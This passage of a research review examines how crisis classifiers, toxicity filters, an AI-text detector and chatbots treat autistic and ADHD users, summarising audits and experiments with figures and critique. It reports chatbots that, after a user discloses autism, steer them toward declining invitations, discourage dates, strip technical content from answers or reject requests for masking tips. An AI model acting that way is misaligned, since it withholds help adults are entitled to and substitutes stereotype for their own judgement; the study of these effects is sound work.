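Repetition is harder to interpret because repetitive behaviour is part of the definition of autism. A chatbot might treat a user's fifth message about the same bad day as a sign of crisis when the user is only thinking it through in their usual way. No study described here shows clinicians making this mistake. Dismissing repetition would also be risky, because 46% of the autistic adults in the SBQ-ASC study said that intense suicidal thoughts typically lasted an hour or more a day, against 18% of the non-autistic adults. The groups may have understood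 the question differently, but someone who keeps returning to suicide should get attention whatever their neurotype.

The evidence on intense interests is about misdiagnosis in general. *Autistic adults’ experiences of accessing and receiving mental health care* calls misdiagnosis common and notes that clinicians often diagnose a mental illness before anyone recognises the person's autism. It also cites higher rates of schizophrenia (4% against 0.46%) and of obsessive-compulsive and related disorders (9% against 0.7%) among autistic adults. Some of these diagnoses may be mistakes, but others are surely correct, and the rates don't show how often a clinician misunderstood an interest. A delusion is a fixed false belief and a clinical obsession is an unwanted thought, whereas people usually enjoy their interests. Despite these differences, a chatbot that receives forty messages about aircraft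 may not be able to tell whether they reflect a delusion, an obsession or an interest.

ADHD and mania could be confused for a similar reason, since both can involve fast speech, restlessness and jumping between ideas. Clinicians distinguish them mainly by their course over time. ADHD begins in childhood and persists, while mania comes in episodes that differ from the person's usual behaviour. One conversation contains little of that history. The driver in OpenAI's example, who hasn't slept and feels invincible, could be manic, but a person with ADHD who has stayed up late with a new project could sound rather similar. The ADHD studies above counted attempts and deaths, not misdiagnoses, so they can't show how often anyone confuses the two.

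The last of these cues is a meltdown, an involuntary outburst of distress when noise, change or demands become too much, or a shutdown, its quieter counterpart. The idea that crisis staff mistake either for a suicidal crisis is also conjecture, and either can overlap with one. In the SBQ-ASC study, 39% of the autistic adults who had attempted suicide reported a sudden urge. A safeguard that ignored every message about a meltdown would therefore be dangerous.

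### What autistic people say about crisis services

Most crisis messages direct the user to a helpline or emergency care, so their value depends partly on how those services treat autistic people. Little research has examined this. The review *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors in People on the Autism Spectrum* reports that none of 28 studies of how autistic people access mental health services mentioned hotlines.

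In *Autistic US Adolescents and Young Adults’ Opinions About the 988*, Rothman, Holmes and colleagues (2025) report the views of 188 autistic people aged 13 to 22 on 988, the US crisis line, which people can call, text or message online. Some liked the idea of talking to a stranger or a trained counsellor. Others feared that the line would send emergency services, and some who had used it described long waits and counsellors who seemed scripted or robotic. Users have made much the same complaint about chatbots' scripted referrals.

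The fear of escalation has a basis in experience. In Disability Scoop's *Autism Increases Odds Of Suicidal Crisis* (2026), Kayla Rodriguez, a 29-year-old autistic woman from the Atlanta area, says she no longer wants to use the 988 crisis line because the police will come and take her to hospital. One hospital stay set off a year of autistic burnout, a form of exhaustion that severely reduces a person's ability to function or tolerate noise and light. She was also disturbed by the death of Alex LaMorie, a 25-year-old autistic man whom police shot in March 2026 after he called 911 during a suicidal crisis. Officers alleged that he had failed to drop a knife.

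Contact with emergency services may not be rare among autistic adults. Tint, Palucka and colleagues followed 40 autistic adults for 12 to 18 months in *Emergency Service Experiences of Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder without Intellectual Disability*, and found that 42.5% visited an emergency department and 32.5% had dealings with the police. In another small sample, described in *A Systematic Review of Autistic People and the Criminal Justice System*, 11 autistic adults, 42% of those who answered, reported that police had used force. Not all of these encounters were mental health crises, and both samples are too small to give a reliable national rate.

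In *‘I did not think they could help me’*, Procyshyn, Moseley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,052 autistic adults and older teenagers in the UK who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts. Only 28% had sought help from the National Health Service (NHS) the last time this happened. Of the 754 who had not, 48% thought the NHS could not help, 34% had previously had bad experiences when seeking help for suicidality, and 33% did not know how to express their thoughts. A quarter feared "being sectioned", or held in hospital under mental health law.

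No respondent chose the option "did not want to be stopped". Procyshyn and colleagues infer that respondents did want support, and the result does undercut the idea that people who avoid services want to be left alone to die. But the people most likely to pick that answer probably don't volunteer for a survey on suicide prevention. The study also had no non-autistic comparison group, and fear of hospital keeps non-autistic people away from services too.

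Autistic people don't reject crisis services altogether. *The best way we can stop suicides* (Moseley, Marsden and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,463 autistic people and 315 supporters in the UK. Some respondents prioritised dedicated helplines, though more prioritised prevention, such as better support in schools. Wilson and colleagues' participants asked for clear, detailed explanations of what would happen next, an idea that also fits autism-adapted safety plans. A crisis message could, for example, state whether a counsellor can call the police, and under what circumstances.

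A banner with a phone number doesn't send anyone to the user's door, but a user who has been through a forced hospital stay may not be sure of that and may write more guardedly the next time. If so, a false positive makes a later false negative more likely, though nobody has measured this effect.

### What this predicts for automated detection

None of these studies tested a chatbot or a classifier, so applying their results to software means making predictions, some of which are more likely to be right than others. Cassidy and colleagues' participants filled in questionnaires. Most of the autistic participants were women who learned as adults that they were autistic, and people with intellectual disability did not take part.

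The safest conclusion is that the same score will not reliably mean the same thing for autistic and non-autistic users. If four questions that specialists carefully wrote and tested do not work identically in the two groups, a company would have to check whether its classifier does.

A system that depends on explicit statements of intent will probably miss some autistic people who lack the words or fear the consequences. It will also miss many non-autistic people. Procyshyn and colleagues cite an English study in which only a third of people who died by suicide had communicated their intention beforehand, and the rates were similar for those with and without evidence of autism.

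The research provides much less support for the prediction that blunt or repetitive writing will set off false alarms. Whether it does depends on what a particular classifier has learned, which can't be determined from a clinical interview.

A chatbot has an advantage over a classifier because it can ask the user questions. Based on the SBQ-ASC, it could ask how long a suicidal thought has lasted today rather than whether the user might act on it someday. This would be easy to try, but better wording may not improve prediction much, because short questionnaires generally predict suicide attempts poorly.

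Training a model on clinicians' judgements would not fully solve the problem either. In a Swedish study that Procyshyn and colleagues cite, doctors had identified risk in only 6% of the people who saw them in the 30 days before dying by suicide. Baker and colleagues write that clinicians feel less able to assess suicide risk in autistic clients than in others.

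## Tests of moderation filters and AI-text detectors

Most of the software that researchers have tested looks for insults and hatred, not distress. Newspapers and social networks use these toxicity classifiers to sort comments. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind a well-known classifier called Perspective, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Crisis classifiers look for distress, so their errors may be different. But both kinds learn from labelled examples, and toxicity classifiers are easier to study because outsiders can send them text and see the scores.

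### Changing one word in a sentence

In 2020 Hutchinson and colleagues reported that toxicity classifiers tended to flag harmless text that mentioned disability. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) describes a likely cause identified in that work. Comments about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction unusually often, so a model trained on them may learn to treat any mention of disability as negative.

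Venkit and Wilson tested for this effect by changing one word in a sentence and keeping the rest fixed, so any change in the score had to come from that word. Their simplest example used TextBlob, a free tool that rates text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). "My neighbour is a tall person" scored 0, and "My neighbour is a beautiful person" scored 0.85. "My neighbour is a blind person" scored −0.50, although the sentence contains nothing negative about the neighbour.

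They then took 211 sentences about disability from Reddit and Twitter, swapped in 20 terms, and ran the results through several tools, including two toxicity models. The developers of one model had trained it to reduce bias against groups. The table gives the average toxicity scores for the tweets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Terms swapped in | Original model | Model trained to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|
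| Everyday words for disabled people, such as "autistic", "deaf" and "mentally handicapped" | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Clinical terms, such as "autism spectrum disorder" and "hearing loss" | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Words for non-disabled people, such as "neurotypical" | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary adjectives, such as "tall" | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The everyday words, including ones that many disabled people choose for themselves, raised the scores a lot, while the clinical terms hardly raised them. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 87% of autistic adults in the United States preferred terms like "autistic person". Someone who follows that preference gets a worse score than someone who uses clinical terms.

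Part of the increase may be reasonable, since many readers find "mentally handicapped" offensive. But both models also gave very high scores to "autistic" in short test sentences that Venkit and Wilson wrote.

Venkit and two colleagues studied the subject again in 2023. Rizvi and colleagues summarise that work as finding that toxicity models tend to classify any disability-related text as toxic. "Any" is surely too strong, because the clinical terms made little difference in 2021.

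A higher score also matters only if it takes a comment over the threshold. If a website removes comments that score above 0.5, a tweet that scores 0.30 stays up. The comments at risk are those already close to the threshold, perhaps because the writer was angry or swore. The website could therefore remove an angry comment in which an autistic person mentions being autistic, but keep an equally angry comment from a neurotypical person.

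### An audit of five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured how often moderation services make mistakes on ordinary comments, which word swaps don't show. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to five services that websites can use to screen text: Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, and the moderation services of Google and OpenAI.

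The comments came from four datasets that already had labels for hateful and harmless text. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people, and HateXplain contains shorter ones. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, contains hateful text that mostly avoids slurs. The researchers used samples in which half the comments were hateful, and compared results for comments about eight groups, including disabled people.

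The main measure for comparing groups was pinned ROC AUC. Ordinary ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. The measure doesn't depend on any threshold, which is useful because most of these services let the customer choose the threshold.

Calculating ROC AUC within one group can hide a bias. Suppose a service gives every comment about disabled people a very high score, but still scores the hateful ones a little higher than the harmless ones. The ranking within the group is perfect, yet the service might score a harmless comment about a wheelchair above a hateful comment about anyone else. Pinned ROC AUC is designed to catch this. It measures how well the service ranks a mixture of the group's comments and an equal number drawn at random from the whole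 dataset.

For comments about disabled people, the results were:

| Service | Civil Comments | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96% | 80% |
| Google | 45% | 41% |
| Microsoft | 67% | 68% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 93% |
| Perspective | 95% | 82% |

Google's service did worse than chance on both datasets, and worse on disability than on any of the other seven groups. Hartmann and colleagues list disabled people among the groups for which moderation is least accurate, but by this measure that is mainly true of Google. The other four services ranked comments about disabled people at least as well as comments about most other groups. OpenAI's 93% for disability on ToxiGen was its best result for any group in that dataset.

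A high pinned ROC AUC doesn't rule out a serious gap in false positives. In the earlier worked example, one group's harmless messages scored half a standard deviation too high, which raised its false positive rate from 1% to 3.4% but would lower pinned ROC AUC only from 99.5% to 99.0%.

On ToxiGen, Google's moderation service flagged up to 99% of the harmless comments about Jewish and disabled people. The audit gives this as the peak for the two groups together, so the rate for disabled people alone may be lower. Across the whole of ToxiGen, the service flagged 39% of harmless comments. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen caution because it expected human moderators to check the flags, but they warn that moderators tend to trust the software. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but couldn't do much to fix a ranking that is worse than chance.

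The audit also found that most services often missed hatred of disabled people, especially in text without slurs. Other groups were affected too. Across all the groups in ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of hateful comments and OpenAI missed 33%. Perspective missed so many largely because its threshold was high. It ranked the comments fairly well (an ordinary ROC AUC of 83%) and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hatred but caused more false alarms.

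To find the cause of the errors, the researchers masked words in misclassified comments and calculated how much each word had raised or lowered the score. "Disabled" was among the words that pushed harmless comments over the threshold. Words such as "brave", "lucky" and "strong" lowered the score and helped hateful comments get through. This combination is bad for disabled people because contempt for them so often takes the form of praise.

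Two of the researchers read a sample and judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, were in fact hateful. The researchers also ran their own word-swap test, but it included only 31 sentences about disability, too few for a firm result.

These figures describe the services as they were in 2024, and their current performance may differ. OpenAI released a new moderation model that September, a month after the last queries, and Microsoft has been phasing out Content Moderator in favour of a newer service, Azure AI Content Safety. Google's 41% shows that a major company was selling a very poor filter for this kind of text in 2024.

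### Who decides what is ableist

An audit like this relies on the dataset's labels being correct. For text about disability they may not be, since disabled and non-disabled people may disagree about what is offensive. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested this with 200 comments, of which they considered 175 ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 not. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each, from 1 to 10. Three toxicity classifiers and four large language models, all available in 2024, scored the same comments.

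| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
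| Gemini | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Phutane and colleagues conclude that the classifiers badly underrate toxicity. The classifiers' scores are far below people's ratings, but the two aren't on the same scale. Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, whereas a person who answers "7" is rating how bad the comment is. Jigsaw warns that a comment scored 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scored 0.7.

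It is fairer to ask whether people and software put the comments in a similar order. On a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Perspective reached 0.36 with disabled raters and OpenAI's classifier 0.57. The language models ranged from 0.36 (GPT-4) to 0.51 (Gemini). So the language models' averages were much closer to those of disabled people, but they were no better than OpenAI's classifier at telling which comments were worst. (The two sets of correlations may not cover exactly the same comments.)

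The largest disagreements were over compliments. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Disabled raters gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" an average of 8.40, while Gemini gave it 2.60. Each of the human averages comes from only a handful of people, but the pattern fits what Hartmann and colleagues found about positive words.

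Both language models also made the opposite mistake, rating harmless comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did, although there were only 25 of these comments. In one, the commenter pointed out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still hurts them. Disabled people rated this comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A website that used such a model to remove ableist comments might also remove objections to ableism.

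Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations, which they often found generic or condescending. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude called this a "fundamental misunderstanding of disability", which is true but would fit almost any ableist remark. A disabled participant was more specific, explaining that many legally blind people have some sight.

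### Autistic annotators and the AUTALIC dataset

AUTALIC addresses the same problem for autism alone. Rizvi and colleagues collected 2,400 Reddit sentences containing words related to autism or disability, along with the sentences around them. Nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled the sentences after training in the history of prejudice against autistic people. Three volunteers read each sentence, and the majority label was ableist for about 10% of the sentences.

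They agreed little, averaging 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Often the answer depended on who was speaking. Many autistic people object to labels like "low-functioning", but a newly self-diagnosed person asking for advice might use one without meaning harm. When it wasn't clear whether the writer was autistic, such sentences were labelled "not ableist", because removing a request for help would be unfair.

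The four language models that Rizvi and colleagues tested agreed even less with the volunteers, averaging 0.09. The researchers looked closely at sentences where the models disagreed with the volunteers' unanimous judgement. Llama had marked 42 of these as ableist, though no volunteer had. In 29 of the 42, autistic people were talking among themselves. In one, the writer described an organisation's view that autistic people are broken, then rejected it. The models flagged the description even though the researchers had supplied the rejection as context.

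Training on part of AUTALIC raised BERT, an older and much smaller language model, from 0.43 to 0.90 on a score that combines precision and recall. The researchers still warn that the model could censor harmless posts.

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues next questioned the majority's labels. Annotators took a questionnaire on autistic traits, another on attitudes to autistic people, and a reaction-time test of implicit bias. The researchers then produced a second set of labels that gave more weight to annotators who were autistic or held accepting attitudes. Each sentence had three annotators, so one person's vote would have to count more than double to outweigh two others who agreed.

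Rizvi and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias* that majority voting underrepresented the views of people close to the autistic community in this comparison. When measured against the weighted labels, language models failed mainly because they relied on keywords and ignored who was speaking.

This method is partly circular. People who already object to medical language about autism will probably score as more accepting, and their votes then count for more in deciding whether medical language is ableist. The result may well be right, but the weighting can't prove that it is.

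Autistic people also disagree with one another about labels. Rizvi and colleagues asked two autistic adults to label 100 AUTALIC sentences independently, and they disagreed on 52, about as many as if each had chosen labels by tossing a coin. They agreed on labels for the disputed sentences after discussing them. A weighted vote can't replace such discussion, because it settles disagreements without anyone giving a reason.

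Both annotators had knowledge that the models lacked. One writer asked whether "autism speak" used to be good. The annotators recognised this as Autism Speaks, a charity that many autistic people dislike, but most of the models interpreted the question as being about how autistic people talk. Another writer told a funny story about their mother's refusal to believe they were autistic, and the model DeepSeek-R1 flagged it as ableist. The detailed comparison covered only 15 sentences, so it gives examples of the errors but doesn't show how common they are.

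### Posts by autistic people and an AI-text detector

Venkit and Wilson, Hartmann and colleagues, and Phutane and colleagues all tested text about disabled people, regardless of who wrote it. AUTALIC is a partial exception because many of its sentences come from autistic people's own forums, but the researchers still found them by searching for words like "autism". None of these studies would have included the message from the woman with the humming light.

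There is much less evidence on text written by disabled people, and the clearest example comes from AI-text detectors. Autistic students and at least one autistic professor have said that people wrongly accused them of using AI. Such accusations matter because two thirds of American teachers said in a 2024 survey that they regularly used these detectors.

In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Summer Chambers and Matthew Kelley tested whether a detector mistakes autistic people's writing for AI text. They gathered 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 autism forums and the rest from 12 general forums where people also tell long personal stories and ask for advice. They kept one post per person. From the general group they removed posts that mentioned autism and posts by anyone who had also posted in the autism group. They also tried to remove posts by relatives of autistic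 people, using phrases like "my daughter" to find them. They then ran the remaining posts through a free detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its model GPT-2.

The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It flagged short posts more often, and posts in the autism forums were shorter, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjustment for date, word length and several other features, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from autism forums. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 24% to 81%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

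The difference is small in absolute terms, about 17 flags per thousand posts compared with 12, but it adds up if people are tested repeatedly. If the errors were independent, a student who hands in 20 essays would have a 29% chance of at least one false accusation at the higher rate and a 21% chance at the lower one. They probably aren't independent, because someone whose style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. In that case, fewer students would be falsely accused, but those students would be accused more often.

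Nobody verified which writers were autistic, but the result would change much only if the two groups were heavily mixed. If 90% of writers in the autism forums and 5% of writers in the general forums were autistic, the true rates would be about 1.8% for autistic writers and 1.2% for non-autistic writers.

A bigger problem is that the two sets of posts covered different topics. People in autism forums write about autism, diagnosis and sensory overload, while the general posts excluded autism by design, so the detector may have reacted to the topic rather than to how autistic people write. Chambers and Kelley acknowledge that a better study would match the topics and confirm by assessment who was autistic. Some of the flagged posts may also have been AI-written, but this seems unlikely to explain the gap, since the detector predates ChatGPT and, in the 300-word test, flagged posts from 2020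 onwards less often than older ones.

The usual explanation for such errors doesn't fit either. Detectors tend to flag text with low perplexity, meaning text in which a language model can easily predict each next word. In this sample, the posts from autism forums were about as hard to predict as the others, or slightly harder, and their sentences varied in length about as much, even though autistic people's writing has a reputation for being formal and repetitive. The study doesn't identify what else made the difference.

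Chambers and Kelley tried only one other detector, and it gave identical scores, probably because it ran the same OpenAI model. The result therefore applies to one old detector, and newer ones could be better or worse.

### From toxicity to crisis detection

These errors do not directly predict how a crisis classifier would behave, because whether a text looks machine-written has little to do with whether its author is in danger. A crisis classifier might flag autistic writers more often than other writers, less often or equally often. The detector study does weaken the assumption that software necessarily treats autistic people like everyone else if it is not told who is autistic. A company that compared only average sentence length and predictability would have had little reason to expect a gap between the groups.

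The word-swap results may be more relevant to users who say they are disabled or neurodivergent. If text about autism often mentions depression and suicide, a crisis classifier could learn to treat "autistic" as a warning sign, much as toxicity models seem to have learned to treat it as an insult. The woman in the invented example might add "I'm autistic" to prevent a misunderstanding and inadvertently make a crisis message more likely. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by sending the same message with and without those words.

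Outside researchers could start by testing OpenAI's moderation service, which was free when Hartmann and colleagues audited it and gives separate scores for self-harm and the intention to self-harm. Their audit lists both categories but used hate speech datasets, so it doesn't measure how accurate the self-harm scores are. Comparing the service's scores for harmless posts from autism forums with those for general posts on the same topics would give a first estimate of false positives. False negatives would be much harder to measure, because a Reddit post rarely reveals what happened to its writer.

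## Experiments on chatbots told that a user is autistic or has ADHD

A chatbot that reads "I'm autistic" can change its whole answer, including what it advises the user to do. Users may want this, since people often disclose in the hope of getting answers that suit them better. Researchers test the effect by sending a chatbot the same request with and without a disclosure and comparing the answers. Most of these experiments concern everyday advice, so they are only indirect evidence about safeguards. But a chatbot that gives more cautious advice after a disclosure might also refuse more often or offer a helpline sooner.

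### Advice about invitations, films and dates

In the largest experiment, Wohn and colleagues wrote a dilemma with two reasonable choices for each of 12 common stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. In the introversion dilemma, the user is tired after work and asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline. Six language models then each wrote 20 variations on every dilemma, making 120 scenarios per stereotype.

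To check that the scenarios measured what they were supposed to, the researchers first told the models that the user had either the stereotyped trait ("introverted", "shy") or the opposite one ("outgoing"). The advice differed significantly between the two in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then ran the scenarios with one of five versions of "I am autistic", and again with no mention of autism. Each model answered every scenario ten times in each of the four conditions, giving about 345,000 answers.

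To measure the effect of disclosure, they used a relative gap:

gap = difference between the two shares / larger of the two shares

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, advised declining the invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers (74.3%) when the user disclosed autism, and in 186 (15.5%) when the user did not. The gap, as a share of the higher rate, is (0.743 − 0.155)/0.743 = 0.79.

This measure depends on which choice we count. If we count advice to join the colleagues instead, the same answers give a gap of 0.70. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the scenarios about choosing between an old favourite and something new, the gap is 0.33 counted one way and 0.86 the other. Plain percentages avoid this problem. The table pools the answers of all six models for the four stereotypes where disclosure had the most consistent effect.

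| Cautious advice | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Largest change in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 16% to 74% |
| Stick with a familiar favourite | 42% | 82% | Llama 4 Scout, 24% to 79% |
| Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | Llama 4 Scout, 49% to 69% |
| Avoid a confrontation | 36% | 43% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 35% to 48% |

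The first row shows a big change. Someone who sought advice on 20 such invitations and always followed it would accept about 13 without disclosing autism and about 5 after disclosing it.

Disclosure significantly shifted the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations across all 12 stereotypes, where chance alone would produce about four. The statistical tests treat ten answers to one scenario as independent, so some of the smaller shifts may not be real. The changes for invitations and favourites are far too large to explain that way. Disclosure made little difference on intelligence, honesty and whether to correct a colleague.

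Telling a chatbot that a user is autistic also didn't always make its advice more timid. GPT-4o mini more often told autistic users to demand that a colleague stop an annoying habit (80% against 71%) and to push their own unusual idea in a group project (82% against 70%).

### Caution or stereotype

These results could mean that the models treat "autistic" as another word for "introverted" or "obsessive". If so, disclosure should matter most in the scenarios where the trait matters most. Wohn and colleagues tested this and found that the average correlation for each model was weak, from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. A few individual correlations were strong, such as 0.77 for GPT-4o mini on creativity. They concluded that stereotypes explain only part of the effect.

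The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, though. Each scenario had only ten answers per condition, so its measured gap is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero even when two effects are related.

In the raw counts, the six models together advised users who called themselves introverted, shy or something similar to decline the invitation 55% of the time, compared with 74% for autistic users. The word "autistic" therefore had a bigger effect than the trait it was supposed to stand for. It also had a bigger effect than the word "obsessive" on advice to stick with a favourite.

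In the scenarios about confrontation, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 were more likely to recommend confrontation to users who called themselves dangerous or intimidating than to users who called themselves calm. But they recommended it less often to users who said they were autistic than to users who disclosed nothing, which suggests that they weren't treating autistic people as dangerous. The pattern looks more like a general tendency to steer autistic people away from stress. If so, removing particular stereotypes from the training data might leave much of the effect in place.

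### What autistic people made of the advice

Eleven autistic adults then discussed examples from the experiment with an interviewer who is also autistic. Their reactions varied. One was furious at advice not to ask someone out, while another thought it made sense in the circumstances. One appreciated not being "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said of the cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Several called such answers infantilising or worried about their effect on vulnerable people. Sometimes the same person liked the caution in one situation and disliked it in another.

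How the researchers presented the results also affected participants' reactions. Some participants assumed the model was being condescending when they saw a bar chart of how disclosure changed its advice, but judged it less harshly after reading its explanation for one of its choices, which referred to the user's comfort.

It's not clear that people should be persuaded by a model's explanation of its choice, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice. Each explanation can also be reasonable when the overall pattern isn't. For example, "You've had a long day, so rest" is fine advice, but a user can't see that the model would have told most other people to go instead of resting.

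Most participants said they would still disclose autism when asking for advice about other people. One suggested asking every question twice, with and without the disclosure. Several preferred to describe particular traits or needs. The researchers picked the examples, and two participants had never used a chatbot, so the interviews show the range of opinion among autistic people but not how common each view is.

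### When a difference counts as a harm

Some difference in the answers is surely appropriate. Wohn and colleagues point out that ignoring a disclosure would be odd, because users disclose to get a different answer. An evening in a loud bar may be harder on an autistic person than on their colleagues, and a friend who knew them well might tell them to go home.

But the friend would be relying on knowledge of that person, while the model has only a group label and a scenario that already describes the user as tired. It could ask whether the bar is noisy or whether the user likes these colleagues. Mistaken advice to stay home is also easy to miss, because people rarely complain about a party they skipped. And if isolation contributes to depression among autistic people, such advice could increase a risk that other safeguards are meant to reduce. No one has followed users to find out whether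 this happens.

The experiment can't settle how often the difference is harmful, partly because its format was artificial. The models had to choose A or B, whereas an ordinary chatbot could suggest going for half an hour and leaving before the karaoke. Participants generally preferred the free-form answers to the charts of forced choices. The prompt also introduced autism with the words "I have the following attribute", which few people would type.

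Real disclosures are often less direct than those in the experiments. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026), 12 disabled adults in the United States described what they tell chatbots about their disabilities. They mostly disclosed a need rather than a diagnosis. Someone with an anxiety disorder, for example, might ask for constructive feedback without saying why. They kept diagnoses for medical questions or for cases where they expected the label to convey something useful. Only one participant selected autism or another form of neurodivergence, and two selected an attention-related disability, so autistic people and people with ADHD may disclose differently. Still, if users rarely say just "I am autistic", the experiments measure the effect of an uncommon kind of disclosure.

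A disclosure can also last much longer in practice than it did in these tests, because some chatbots now store facts between conversations. Taheri and colleagues found that disability information carried over into contexts where participants felt it didn't belong. They cite an analysis of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users, in which ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. Someone who mentions autism once, while asking about earplugs, might get more cautious advice about a job offer a year later without knowing why.

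There is no large set of ratings in which autistic people state their goals, then judge answers without knowing which ones followed a disclosure. Wohn and colleagues call for data on how autistic and neurotypical people evaluate answers, and suggest that users could set the balance between comfort and challenge.

### Profiles, instructions and advice to mask

The six models in that experiment are old for the field. Gupta and Buryi tested newer ones, GPT-5's chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both companies have released newer models since. Their benchmark, NDBench, contains 24 requests. Some ask for help with planning or a technical explanation, and others describe distress. The rest are "masking bait", in which the user asks how to seem more normal. In one, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act normal.

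The two models answered each of 24 requests under three conditions. In the first, they had no system prompt. In the second, the system prompt described a neurodivergent user's traits and preferred style of answer. The third added explicit instructions to this profile, including one not to advise the user to mask. The experiment used four profiles, covering autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD, and produced 576 answers in total.

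Two language models then acted as judges and scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

| Average masking score | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5's chat model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone hardly changed the models' advice to mask, or act normal, while the instructions cut it by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5. The profile alone did change the models' style: their answers had more headings and were somewhat longer, and words like "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to fewer than one for every two answers.

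The instructions in the third condition said not to give such advice, so the fall there mainly shows that the models follow an instruction, though imperfectly. This is useful to a company writing a system prompt, but it isn't evidence that a model understands why masking can be harmful.

The lower score may not always be better. A user who asks how to seem normal may have a manager who is looking for an excuse to fire them. They may understand the harms of masking and still want tips. A chatbot that declines to help an autistic adult mask also makes a decision for them, much like one that tells them to skip the party. When given the instructions, both models rejected the premise of the question about the boss, and one told the user, "You don't need to force yourself to act normal". Both also offered ways to decode what the boss meant, which may well be more helpful. But no neurodivergent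 person rated any of the answers, so the benchmark doesn't measure which kind users would prefer.

The judges also scored five other qualities, but they agreed well enough on only one, how well the answer acknowledged the user's experience. They agreed about as often as chance would predict on stereotyping, pathologising and refusal, and their agreement on infantilisation was also too poor to use. The four qualities without usable scores include those that matter most for safeguards.

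Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement, can be low even when judges are careful, if what they are rating is rare. Suppose two judges each find one refusal in 100 answers, but in different answers. They agree on 98 of the 100, yet alpha is just below zero, no better than chance. Gupta and Buryi report that these harms were at or near the bottom of the scale throughout, which weakens the claim that chatbots routinely patronise neurodivergent users. But ordinary requests for planning help give a model little reason to refuse, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether a profile makes refusals more likely.

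### Simpler answers to difficult questions

In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) later tested directly for one kind of infantilisation. They gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 500 difficult questions from ten subjects, including physics, law and medicine. They asked each question first on its own and then after each of 26 disclosures. Some disclosures were a single sentence, such as "I am autistic" or "I have ADHD". Others were an earlier request in the same conversation, such as an autistic user asking for literal assignment requirements.

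The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how much technical content the answer lost compared with the plain one. Formal notation counted for 45% of the score, coverage of the original points for 30%, technical vocabulary for 15%, and words like "therefore" for 10%. The average loss was 0.34 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.39), and it was greatest in physics and mathematics. In one example, a user who had asked about screen reader settings then asked the model to derive an equation for pricing options. The model left out the mathematics and compared options to insurance.

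The average is hard to interpret because the score counts losses but not gains. Suppose a model answers the same question twice with no disclosure, using ten symbols per 100 words in one answer and eight in the other. If the answer with ten comes first, the score records a notation loss of 20%, but if it comes second, the score records zero rather than a gain. Random variation alone therefore produces an average loss of 10% across the two orders. The experiment generated only one answer per condition and did not compare answers given without disclosure with each other, so its results can't show how much of the 0.34 is noise.

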